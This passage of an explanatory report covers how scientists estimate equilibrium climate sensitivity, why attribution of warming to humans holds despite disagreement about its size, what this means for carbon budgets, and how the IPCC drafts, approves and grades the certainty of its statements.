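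The IPCC allows for the pattern effect by adding 0.5 ± 0.5 to the α inferred from past warming. In the illustration, a correction of 0.5 raises the ECS from 2.5 to about 3.6 °C, and a correction of 1.0 raises it to 6.7 °C. The historical record is therefore good evidence against a very low sensitivity but cannot rule out a very high one. The correction also removed much of the conflict that had troubled the IPCC's scientists in 2013.

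The third line of evidence was ancient climates. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, carbon dioxide was much scarcer and ice sheets covered large parts of the northern continents. Scientists estimate the forcing from the extent of the ice and from old air trapped in ice cores. They estimate the temperature from chemical and biological traces in sediments. If the sensitivity were very high, the planet should have been colder than these traces indicate. Sherwood and colleagues found this the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C. They also used evidence from a warm period about three million years ago, when carbon dioxide was roughly as high as in recent decades.

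Estimates from ancient climates are also uncertain. For the same glacial period, Sherwood and colleagues found a most probable sensitivity of 2.6 °C, while another team found 3.8 °C. Feedbacks may also have been different in a colder world.

### Combining the evidence

Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence with Bayesian statistics, a method for updating probabilities. They started with a prior, a distribution of probability over possible values before considering the evidence. For each value they then asked how probable the observed evidence would be if that value were true, which statisticians call the likelihood. If the lines of evidence are independent, the updated probability of each value is proportional to

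prior × likelihood from physics × likelihood from past warming × likelihood from ancient climates

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this narrows the range. Suppose the ECS can only be 2, 3 or 5 °C, and each value starts with a probability of one-third. The three lines of evidence each have a likelihood of 1 if the ECS is 3 °C. Their likelihoods are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 if it is 2 °C, and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 if it is 5 °C. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 1 for 3 °C, 0.075 for 2 °C and 0.08 for 5 °C. The probability of 3 °C rises to 87%, while 2 °C falls to about 6% and 5 °C to about 7%, although no single line of evidence came close to excluding either.

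The multiplication can also produce false precision, because it counts a mistaken assumption twice if two lines of evidence share it. Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to help interpret all three lines, so all three could have shared an error. They repeated the calculation with different priors, with allowances for shared errors, and with whole lines left out.

Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, which stayed between 2.3 and 4.5 °C under the tests they considered plausible. The 90% range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C and stayed between 2.0 and 5.7 °C under the same tests. They advised more caution about the 90% ranges, because the extremes of a distribution depend more on assumptions that are hard to check.

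The IPCC's scientists used this work a year later and added a fourth line of evidence, emergent constraints. To find one, researchers compare many climate models and look for a relationship between each model's ECS and something observable, such as the warming since the 1970s. They then use the real observation to judge which values of ECS are realistic. The technique is young, and a relationship between two outputs of a few dozen models can easily arise by chance, so the IPCC widened the resulting range.

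| Evidence in the 2021 IPCC report | Central estimate of ECS, °C | Very likely range or limit, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of the feedbacks | 3.4 | 2.1 to 7.7 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 2.5 to 3.5 | above 1.8 |
| Ancient climates | 3.3 to 3.4 | above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4 to 3.3 | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| All evidence combined | 3 | 2 to 5 |

The IPCC's scientists also judged from ancient climates alone that the ECS was likely below 4.5 °C. They used expert judgment to set the combined range, rounding to the nearest half degree and checking it against the Bayesian result. They set the ends of the likely range, 2.5 and 4 °C, about halfway between the best estimate and the ends of the very likely range.

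Most of the improvement since 1979 has been at the low end. Charney's committee included 1.5 °C in its range, and the IPCC now considers it virtually certain that the ECS is higher than that. The high end has moved less, and the IPCC could not rule out values above 5 °C. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, still describe the remaining range as large and attribute it mainly to uncertainty in the net feedback.

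### The models that ran too hot

Shortly before the 2021 report, modelling groups released a new generation of climate models. Some had an ECS above 5 °C, and the average was higher than in the previous generation. This was awkward for the IPCC, which had relied on models' sensitivities as its main evidence up to its 2001 report.

Part of the cause was an improvement in how models simulate clouds. Clouds over the Southern Ocean contain many droplets that stay liquid below freezing, and most earlier models had simulated too few of them. When ice in a cloud turns into liquid droplets, the cloud brightens and reflects more sunlight, which reduces warming. The earlier models had too much ice to begin with, so they probably exaggerated this cooling effect. The newer models start with more liquid, so their clouds brighten less as the planet warms. Fixing an error can make a model's overall sensitivity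 less realistic if that error had been offsetting another.

A model's success in reproducing past warming does not show that its sensitivity is correct. According to the IPCC, the models' sensitivities do not correlate with the amount of warming they simulate since 1850. Many highly sensitive models also simulate strong cooling from aerosols, which offsets their extra response to greenhouse gases.

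The IPCC's scientists set the assessed range without using the models' own ECS values. They had already used models to interpret the other evidence, so the main reason was to avoid counting the same information twice. Some of the hottest models also fitted recent warming and ancient climates less well. The scientists based their temperature projections on several kinds of evidence too, which gave a narrower range than the models alone. They kept the hot models to illustrate improbable but dangerous outcomes that current evidence cannot rule out.

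### The case for a lower sensitivity

Nicholas Lewis, an independent British researcher, has argued for many years that the IPCC's estimates are too high. In 2022 he reworked the calculation by Sherwood and colleagues and got a median of about 2.2 °C, with a 66% range of roughly 1.8 to 2.7 °C. Lewis (2025) explains in *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* that he used the same kinds of evidence as they did.

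He made three main changes. He replaced their prior, which he considered subjective, with one computed by a mathematical rule. He corrected what he regarded as an error in how they estimated likelihoods. And he revised many of the input values, partly to reflect newer studies.

Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest challenged Lewis's analysis in 2024 and questioned whether anyone had narrowed the uncertainty since 2020. One of their objections was that he had used the historical record to rule out a high sensitivity. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"*, denied doing so and maintained that the errors he had found were real.

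The statistical dispute probably matters less than the inputs. By Lewis's own account, the faulty likelihood method made high sensitivities look less probable than they should, so correcting it would tend to raise the estimate. Sherwood and colleagues had also tried other priors without getting a result as low as his. Some of the input values are open to reasonable disagreement. For instance, Lewis and the climate scientist Thorsten Mauritsen found a weaker pattern effect when they used different records of sea surface temperature. The IPCC took that finding seriously and allowed for a correction as small as zero. However, a low overall estimate requires several inputs to be low at once, and in its 2021 assessment the IPCC did not find that combination the most probable.

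### The case for a higher sensitivity

James Hansen, a former director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thinks the IPCC's estimate is too low. He and his colleagues estimated the ECS at about 4.8 °C in *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023) and at about 4.5 °C in 2025. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2025), Hansen and Kharecha state with more than 99% confidence that the ECS is substantially above 3 °C.

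Estimates of climate sensitivity rely partly on the ice ages. Hansen and colleagues estimate that the planet was about 7 °C colder at the Last Glacial Maximum, whereas Sherwood and colleagues used about 5 °C. A larger temperature change from a similar forcing implies a higher sensitivity.

Their other argument is that aerosol cooling grew stronger between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate. This would have offset more of the warming from greenhouse gases, so the climate would have to be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. In the earlier illustration, lowering the forcing from 2.7 to 2.1 watts per square metre raises the ECS from 2.5 to 3.6 °C, without any pattern effect. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, also attribute much of the recent jump in temperature to cleaner shipping fuel, which has reduced the sulphate pollution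 that brightens clouds over the oceans.

The temperature record alone cannot settle the aerosol argument, because it fits both a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling and a lower one with weak cooling. Scientists also have no precise measurements of aerosol forcing for most of the twentieth century. Other researchers attribute the recent jump to several causes, including a warm phase in the Pacific, according to Inside Climate News' *New Research Led by James Hansen Documents Global Warming Acceleration*.

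The ice-age argument is also contestable. Studies of the full series of glacial cycles produce high sensitivities, some above 5 °C, but the IPCC has low confidence in them because the forcing from changing ice sheets is so uncertain. Hansen and Kharecha blame the IPCC's lower figure on excessive reliance on global models. That criticism has some merit, because the IPCC's scientists needed models to interpret every kind of evidence, but they did stop using the models' own sensitivities. Confidence above 99% seems hard to justify when the result depends on two disputed quantities.

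Hansen has also offered a forecast as a test. In June 2026, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* that the year would set a global temperature record, basing the prediction on high sensitivity. The test is weak because natural fluctuations in the Pacific can raise a single year's temperature whatever the sensitivity is.

### New evidence from Earth's energy imbalance

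Satellites have measured the growth of Earth's energy imbalance since the start of this century, and researchers are now using that growth to test high and low estimates of climate sensitivity. Sherwood, Meyssignac and Mauritsen (2025) report in *Earth trapping more heat than forecast* that the imbalance has more than doubled in 20 years, well beyond what most models simulate. Its ten-year average reached a record in 2025, according to *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026).

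The energy equation shows why a fast-growing imbalance is easier to explain if the sensitivity is high. Suppose the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre while the planet warms by 0.5 °C. If α is −1.8, which means a low sensitivity, the warming offsets 0.9 of the extra watt and the imbalance grows by only 0.1. If α is −0.8, which means a higher sensitivity, the warming offsets only 0.4 and the imbalance grows by 0.6.

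Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared climate models with satellite data for 2001 to 2023. Both the sunlight that Earth absorbs and the infrared that it emits have increased. Models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce these trends, particularly when the researchers considered the two separately. According to a summary of the same title from CICERO, Myhre's institute in Oslo, the comparison covered 37 models, and those with a sensitivity below 2.9 °C had this problem. If the result holds, the lower half of the IPCC's range is less probable than the 2021 report suggested, and Lewis's estimate is harder to defend.

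*Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, from the Frontiers Planet Prize, reports that many highly sensitive models match the satellite data well. This does not show that Hansen is right. The imbalance could also have grown because aerosol pollution fell faster than the models assume, or partly because of natural fluctuations. In a February 2026 study, Yukimoto and colleagues found that 15 recent models absorbed too little sunlight, especially after 2010. Scientists have not settled why, according to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*. Also in 2026, researchers who compared models with the size of the imbalance instead of its trend found that moderate sensitivities fitted best. Satellite records are also short, and a trend over two decades may not represent the feedbacks that will operate over centuries.

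### How much individual scientists differ

An IPCC range is a collective judgment, so it does not show how much the scientists behind it disagree. Researchers have studied this disagreement through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities or ranges. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research.

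Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995). Each scientist gave a probability distribution for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Most distributions were wide and overlapped heavily, but one scientist was almost certain that the warming would be well below 1 °C. On most questions, though not on climate sensitivity, Morgan and Keith found more disagreement than official assessments usually conveyed.

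Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues, including Morgan and Keith, interviewed 14 leading scientists for a 2010 study, *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories of radiative forcing*. They specified the future forcing so that differences in the answers would reflect views about the climate, not about emissions. Even with a moderate rise in forcing, the scientists' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C. In some cases, the middle halves of two scientists' probability distributions did not overlap.

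Ten of the 14 also gave a probability of more than 17% that the ECS was above 4.5 °C, the upper limit of the IPCC's "likely" range. Zickfeld and colleagues interpreted that range as allowing at most a 17% chance of a higher value, so most of these scientists thought high values were more likely than the range implied.

Despite these differences, all 14 ranked clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures, and they agreed on which measurements would help most to reduce that uncertainty. Experts on AI risk would need similar agreement to narrow their differences by research, because their probabilities alone do not show what they disagree about.

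A single probability distribution may also make a scientist's views look more definite than they are. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) tested this by asking climate scientists to choose between bets, some of which depended on the value of climate sensitivity. Someone with definite probabilities should choose consistently. A significant minority of the scientists did not, because they considered the evidence too ambiguous to support exact probabilities, even though their field had studied climate sensitivity for decades.

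## Why doubt about sensitivity leaves the finding on human causation standing

A scientist who puts the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) at 2 °C and one who puts it at 5 °C can attribute nearly the same amount of past warming to people, because attribution starts from warming that has already happened. A climate model with the wrong sensitivity simulates too much or too little of that warming, and the regression step in fingerprinting corrects the amount.

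### Two models with nearly the same answer

Suppose two models, one with low sensitivity and one with high sensitivity, simulate the warming people have caused since the late nineteenth century. The numbers in this table are invented but fairly realistic.

| Warming in °C | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s | Scaling factor | Attributed warming, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | | |
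| Low-sensitivity model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| High-sensitivity model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

With a single pattern, the regression calculates the scaling factor by multiplying each simulated value by the observed one, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared simulated values. For the low-sensitivity model this gives

(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.1) ÷ (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.96 ÷ 0.69 = 1.39

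Multiplying the model's 0.8 °C by 1.39 gives 1.11 °C. The same calculation scales the other model's 1.4 °C down to 1.12 °C. Scaling therefore reduces the difference between the models from 0.6 °C to 0.01 °C.

Scaling changes the size of a pattern but not its shape, so it cannot make every cause fit. Suppose a model simulates a solar contribution of 0.1 °C in the 1930s, 0.1 °C in the 1970s and nothing in the 2010s. With the best-fitting factor of 2.5, the Sun would account for about 0.25 °C in each of the two earlier decades, but for none of the 1.1 °C in the 2010s, however sensitive the planet was.

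*Constraining human contributions to observed warming since the pre-industrial period* (Gillett, Kirchmeier-Young and colleagues, 2021) reports the 13-model comparison mentioned earlier, which used five-year averages of global temperature from 1850 to 2019. CanESM5, a Canadian model with an ECS of about 5.6 °C, clearly overestimated the response to human activity. MIROC6, a Japanese model with an ECS of about 2.6 °C, underestimated it, as did two others. Even so, once the models' responses were scaled to fit observations, their estimates of human-caused warming generally agreed. The regression detected human influence with all but one model, which simulated almost no warming before 1980 and so did not match the observed pattern over time.

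Gillett and colleagues also tested whether the method works when the planet's true response differs from the models'. They treated a simulation from one model as the real temperature record, used the other 12 models to estimate how much each cause had contributed, and compared the estimates with the true contributions in the first model. They repeated this for 105 simulations. The 90% ranges contained the true value 91% of the time for greenhouse gases, 90% for aerosols and 79% for natural causes. The method therefore worked well across models with a wide range of sensitivities, though the test could not reveal an error that all 13 models share.

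One of the three studies behind the IPCC's figure for human-caused warming assumed no value for climate sensitivity. Haustein, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A real-time Global Warming Index*, used simple equations to turn estimates of past forcing into a pattern of warming over time, then used regression to estimate its size. They still had to assume how quickly the planet responds, so they tried a wide range of response speeds, including cases where the transient climate response (TCR) was anywhere from 20% to 80% of the ECS. This changed their estimate of human-caused warming, 1.01 °C, by less than 0.01 °C, whereas uncertainty about past forcing could have raised it by up to 0.19 °C.

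### Why scientists know the total better than its parts

Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett (2021) estimated that people had warmed the planet by 1.15 °C by 2020, give or take 0.15 °C. They put the warming from greenhouse gases at 1.54 ± 0.33 °C and the effect of other human factors, mostly aerosol cooling, at −0.39 ± 0.28 °C. If the errors in these two parts were independent, the error in the total would be

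√(0.33² + 0.28²) = 0.43 °C

The actual error is about a third of that, which implies a correlation of roughly −0.9 between the two errors. An estimate with too much greenhouse warming must also have too much aerosol cooling, or the sum would not match the thermometer record.

Nobody has directly measured the total radiative forcing from human activity, so errors in the estimates of its parts need not offset each other. The IPCC puts the forcing from greenhouse gases since 1750 at 3.84 watts per square metre, give or take 0.38. Adding aerosols and the other human factors gives a total of 2.72, give or take 0.76, which is twice the uncertainty of the greenhouse part.

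This difference largely explains why scientists are more certain about attribution than about sensitivity. Attributing the warming requires knowing how much of it people caused. Calculating sensitivity from the same record also requires knowing how much forcing produced the warming. In the earlier illustration, the planet had warmed by 1.2 °C and had an energy imbalance of 0.8 watts per square metre. If the forcing was 3.48, the top of the IPCC's range, the ECS is 1.8 °C. If it was 1.96, the bottom of the range, the ECS is 4.1 °C. In either case, people may have caused all 1.2 °C.

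### Where doubt about sensitivity could matter

The two questions are not completely separate. Although an error in the amount of aerosol cooling mostly cancels out of the total, an error in its timing distorts the shape of the human pattern. Gillett and colleagues found that, for six of the 13 models, the regression left more of the temperature record unexplained than natural fluctuations should account for. They suspected that these models had made the mid-twentieth century too cool. The problem disappeared when they averaged all 13 models. The average appeared to exaggerate aerosol cooling by about 30% but got the greenhouse response about right.

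Internal variability also affects both questions. A planet with a high sensitivity is slow to get rid of extra heat, so its natural fluctuations should last longer and grow larger, and scientists testing for human influence should allow for somewhat more of them. There is also evidence that models understate these fluctuations. Eyring and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Thomas Laepple and Peter Huybers, who compared models with traces of past ocean temperatures. At the scale of centuries, the variance in the models was at least ten times too small, which means fluctuations about three times too small.

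It would be a serious problem for attribution if models understated natural variability in the global average temperature. But researchers found that the largest 51-year temperature trends between 850 and 1850 were almost identical in models and in reconstructions of global temperature. Eyring and colleagues judged the models' variability realistic enough for attribution, though they acknowledged low agreement among studies of variability over decades. Natural variability also cannot easily explain the cooling of the upper stratosphere.

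A sensitivity close to zero would defeat the finding that humans caused the warming. If the ECS were 0.3 °C, the forcing since 1750 should have warmed the planet by only about 0.2 °C. The regression could still match the record by multiplying the human pattern by five or six, but a factor that large would suggest that something else had caused most of the warming. An estimate well below 1 °C, such as the outlier in Morgan and Keith's 1995 interviews, therefore casts doubt on the human cause.

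Attribution therefore depends on the bottom of the sensitivity range, not on its width or the dispute about its top. The physics of the feedbacks and the evidence from ancient climates each support a lower limit similar to the IPCC's 1.5 °C, without assuming that the known forcings caused the warming since the nineteenth century. Scientists do make that assumption when they calculate sensitivity from the record of that warming, so relying on a lower limit that came only from that record would be circular.

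### The range came before the finding

Scientists had a range for sensitivity before they could attribute any warming to people. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius posed the question in terms of doubled carbon dioxide in 1896, according to The Foster Lab's *Narrowing in on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, and Charney's committee published its range in 1979. The IPCC first reported a discernible human influence in 1995 and first stated the human cause as a fact in 2021.

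Scientists could calculate climate sensitivity from physics and early climate models without waiting for the planet to warm, but they couldn't attribute warming to humans until it was larger than natural fluctuations. Better observations and longer records then strengthened the finding on human causation, while the estimated range for sensitivity hardly changed before 2021.

Manabe and Wetherald predicted stratospheric cooling in 1967, before anyone had the satellite measurements to check it. This timing also strengthens the evidence, because they could not have chosen the theory to fit the data. The IPCC reports that past projections of global temperature have broadly agreed with later observations, especially after correcting for differences between the forcings scientists assumed and those that occurred.

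An early range is not a sign that a field has failed, but the theory behind the 1979 range only gave scientists a reason to expect warming. To establish that people were warming the planet, they still had to observe the warming and rule out other causes.

### Keeping human choices separate from physics

Attribution concerns emissions that have already happened, whereas a projection also depends on the scenario. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how much of the uncertainty in temperature projections comes from the choice of scenario and how much from the climate itself. They divided it into three parts:

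total variance = model uncertainty + internal variability + scenario uncertainty

Model uncertainty is the difference between projections from models that receive the same forcing, which arises partly because the models have different sensitivities. Hawkins and Sutton estimated it by fitting a smooth curve to each projection from 15 models and measuring the spread of the curves. They estimated internal variability from the fluctuations around each curve. For scenario uncertainty, they averaged all the models under each of three emissions scenarios and measured the spread of the averages.

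An example with invented numbers shows how the division works. Suppose two models project warming of 1.5 and 2.5 °C by 2100 under low emissions, and 3 and 5 °C under high emissions. The scenario averages are 2 and 4 °C, so the variance between scenarios is 1. The variance between models is 0.25 under low emissions and 1 under high emissions, or 0.625 on average. If internal variability is negligible by 2100, human choice accounts for 1 ÷ (1 + 0.625), or about 62%, of the total variance.

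The shares change with the length of the projection. For the first decade, Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability accounted for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, disagreement between models was the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth, the choice of scenario was the largest over much of the globe, although model disagreement still dominated at high latitudes. They thought better science could reduce much of the uncertainty for the next few decades, but climate research cannot reduce scenario uncertainty.

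Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the analysis with newer models. They also used sets of many simulations from a single model, which separate its response to forcing from its natural fluctuations more reliably than a fitted curve. For global temperature, the scenarios again became the largest source of uncertainty by about mid-century. For global precipitation, disagreement between the newest models still accounted for more than 60% of the uncertainty in the last decade of this century. Separating human choice from physics is therefore useful for any climate variable, but human choice does not always become the largest source of uncertainty.

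These shares depend on which scenarios the researchers include, since adding a more extreme one increases the spread. The scenarios have no probabilities attached. Lehner and colleagues report that critics faulted Hawkins and Sutton's original graph for appearing to present the average of the scenarios as a best estimate, when that average is no more likely than any single scenario. Combining everything into one probability would also hide from governments how much of the warming depends on their decisions.

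### Which policy conclusions hold across the range

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so its concentration keeps rising while emissions remain high. That causes further warming at any sensitivity in the IPCC's range. If the concentration stopped rising, warming would still continue for a time because the ocean warms slowly, so the concentration has to fall to hold the temperature steady.

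Once people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, a state called net zero, its concentration in the air falls because the ocean and land continue to absorb some of it. This reduces the forcing and roughly offsets the delayed warming, so warming from carbon dioxide stops close to when emissions reach net zero.

The offset is easier to achieve if the sensitivity is low. The IPCC's approximation for ocean heat uptake, described earlier, implies that the forcing must eventually fall by roughly 30% if the ECS is 2 °C, and by roughly half if it is 5 °C, to hold the temperature permanently at the level it has reached. At the high end, some warming might continue after net zero unless people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Governments would need to reach at least about net zero at either end of the range, but they can be less sure that net zero would be enough.

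The remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming reaches a given limit, depends much more on climate sensitivity. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, and the IPCC's 2021 report gives a best estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves 0.63 °C before it reaches 2 °C. Dividing 0.63 by 0.45 gives a budget of 1,400 billion tonnes.

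The table repeats this calculation for three sensitivities, assuming for simplicity that warming per tonne rises in proportion to the TCR. The last column uses Forster and colleagues' figure of about 43 billion tonnes for 2025 emissions.

| ECS, °C | Approximate TCR, °C | Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, °C | Remaining budget for 2 °C, billion tonnes | Years at 2025 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
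| 2 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 1,830 | 43 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1,400 | 33 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 1,060 | 25 |

The budget varies less than the ECS because warming over the coming decades depends on the TCR, which has a narrower range. The top and bottom rows still differ by 18 years of emissions, enough to change a government's timetable. A full calculation would also include other greenhouse gases, the loss of aerosol cooling, and uncertainty about how much carbon the ocean and land will absorb.

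For the stricter limit of 1.5 °C, IGCC, the project behind the annual update by Forster and colleagues, estimates a remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about three years of current emissions. This is a central estimate, and because the remaining budget is so small, even a modest error in the estimated warming to date or warming per tonne would change it considerably.

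### Five conditions for agreeing on a cause without agreeing on its size

Climate scientists could state the human cause of global warming as a fact while they disagreed about climate sensitivity because their field met five conditions. Experts on another subject, such as AI risk, would need to meet similar conditions to do the same.

1. Scientists observed an effect and excluded its rival causes. In 1990 they already had the theory and a range for the sensitivity, but they could not yet exclude natural variability.
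2. The disputed number belongs to a theory that all the main sides share. Lewis and Hansen reach very different sensitivities, but both reason from forcing and feedbacks, so they can identify the inputs on which they disagree.
3. Observations limit how far the number can vary. The most important limit for attribution is the lower one, because a sensitivity near zero would undermine the finding about the cause.
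4. Scientists keep human choices separate from the physical response. Two people who expect very different emissions can still agree on how much warming a given scenario would cause.
5. At least one conclusion that matters for policy holds across the whole range. Carbon dioxide emissions have to fall to about net zero whether the ECS is 2 or 5 °C, so governments can act on that before scientists settle the number.

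## How the IPCC grades certainty and reaches agreed wording

The IPCC's member governments approved a 2021 summary that includes both the finding that people caused global warming and the range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). The IPCC has written rules about who may draft and change such statements, and a fixed vocabulary for how certain each one is.

### From published studies to a draft chapter

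An IPCC assessment has three main volumes, each from a separate working group. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III ways to limit climate change. Governments elect a small committee of scientists, called a bureau, to run each group. The IPCC's procedures set out the steps (IPCC, 2013).

| Step | Who decides the content | What governments can do |
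|---|---|---|
| Outline | Governments, starting from a proposal by experts | Add, reword or remove topics |
| Choice of authors | The working group's bureau | Nominate candidates |
| First draft | Lead authors, who then receive experts' comments | Read it |
| Second draft and draft summary | Authors, who then receive comments from experts and governments | Comment in writing |
| Final summary for policymakers | Governments, line by line, with the authors present | Change or delete sentences |
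| Full report | Lead authors | Accept it as a whole |

For the 2021 report, Piers Forster and Trude Storelvmo led the chapter that assessed climate sensitivity. Four of its 12 main authors, including Forster, had also worked on the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, one of the chapter's most important sources. These four knew the subject well but were partly judging their own work, so outside review was important.

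The procedures require lead authors to identify conflicting views that have significant scientific support, and the arguments for each. When the bureau chooses the authors, it must also look for a range of scientific views, a mix of countries, and a mix of newcomers and veterans.

Experts normally get eight weeks to review the first draft. The seventh assessment has just passed this stage, with expert review of its Working Group I draft scheduled from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026). One chapter received more than 4,000 comments, according to *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026), an account of the authors' meeting in Tanzania the following month.

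Reviewers cannot force a change, but each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who check that the authors properly considered every substantive comment. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), they also make sure the text reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can see how the authors dealt with an objection.

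### Line-by-line approval

Government delegates then meet for about a week to approve the summary. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes the sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, delegates ask for changes, and the authors respond from a podium. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors informally in a corner of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a formal side meeting run by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the full session, and delegates approve it when nobody asks to speak. If delegates still cannot agree, they can record the disagreement, for example in a footnote, or delete the sentence.

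In practice, governments cannot change the meaning of a sentence without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

The 2021 sentence about human influence went through the same process. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book about the IPCC, quotes a record of the negotiations. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally". Delegates proposed, as a compromise, that the sentence refer to warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the whole climate system. India argued that certainty differed among the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, co-chair of Working Group I, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the other authors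 agreed. Saudi Arabia accepted the compromise after a small editorial change. The governments narrowed what the sentence covered, since the climate system also includes ice and living things, but did not weaken its certainty.

At the same session, Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The authors kept the qualifier because natural fluctuations could temporarily hide the difference.

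Governments have more power over what the summary leaves out. In 2014, delegates fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol, because both could have affected the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for policymakers. De Pryck also reports that oil-producing countries have opposed the term "fossil fuel" in report outlines, before anyone had written a chapter.

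A small group of countries generally dominates the sessions. *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) found that governments' involvement varies by topic, so the same delegations may not dominate every discussion.

The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters of the full report, which delegates do not edit. Once governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may make only minor editorial corrections and changes that bring the text into line with the summary. They must list the changes made to match the summary in writing. Seitz's attack on the 1995 report concerned late revisions to a chapter, and a written list makes such revisions easier to check.

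The need for consensus can also delay the whole assessment. Governments have disagreed about the timetable for the seventh report since January 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in December 2026 they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable talks again, until March. The main dispute is whether all three volumes should appear in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in 2028.

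### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the two scales that IPCC authors use to describe certainty.

Authors use the confidence scale to rate how well founded a finding is. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Stronger evidence and greater agreement both tend to raise the level, but two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same pair of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the two ratings and give no confidence level.

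Confidence is not a probability, and "high confidence" has no percentage attached. Probabilities belong to the likelihood scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
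| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors may get the probability from statistics, models or experts' judgments. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

The note also advises authors on how precise to be. If scientists barely understand a process, authors should describe only the evidence and agreement. If scientists know the direction of a change but not its size, authors should give a confidence level where possible. If authors can defend a range, they should give its probability, and if they can defend a full probability distribution, they should present that. A statement of fact, such as the 2021 finding on human influence, needs no qualifier. A field can therefore use the system before it has reliable probabilities.

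### The sensitivity statement on both scales

The IPCC's 2021 statement on ECS uses both scales. The ECS has at least a 66% chance of being in the likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and at least a 90% chance of being in the very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. If the probabilities are exactly 66% and 90%, there is a 24% chance that the ECS is between 2 and 2.5 °C or between 4 and 5 °C. The statement doesn't specify how the remaining 10% is split between values below 2 °C and values above 5 °C. If the split is even, there is a 5% chance that the ECS is above 5 °C.

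The four kinds of evidence described earlier help explain why the IPCC had high confidence in the lower limit of 2 °C but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C. The lower limits from all four agreed closely, but only emergent constraints, the newest technique, gave a very likely range that ended at 5 °C.

Authors do not normally need to state their confidence alongside a likelihood, because under the note that confidence should be high or very high. The "medium" confidence given for 5 °C therefore means that the evidence for that limit is weaker than usual.

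### How the scales developed

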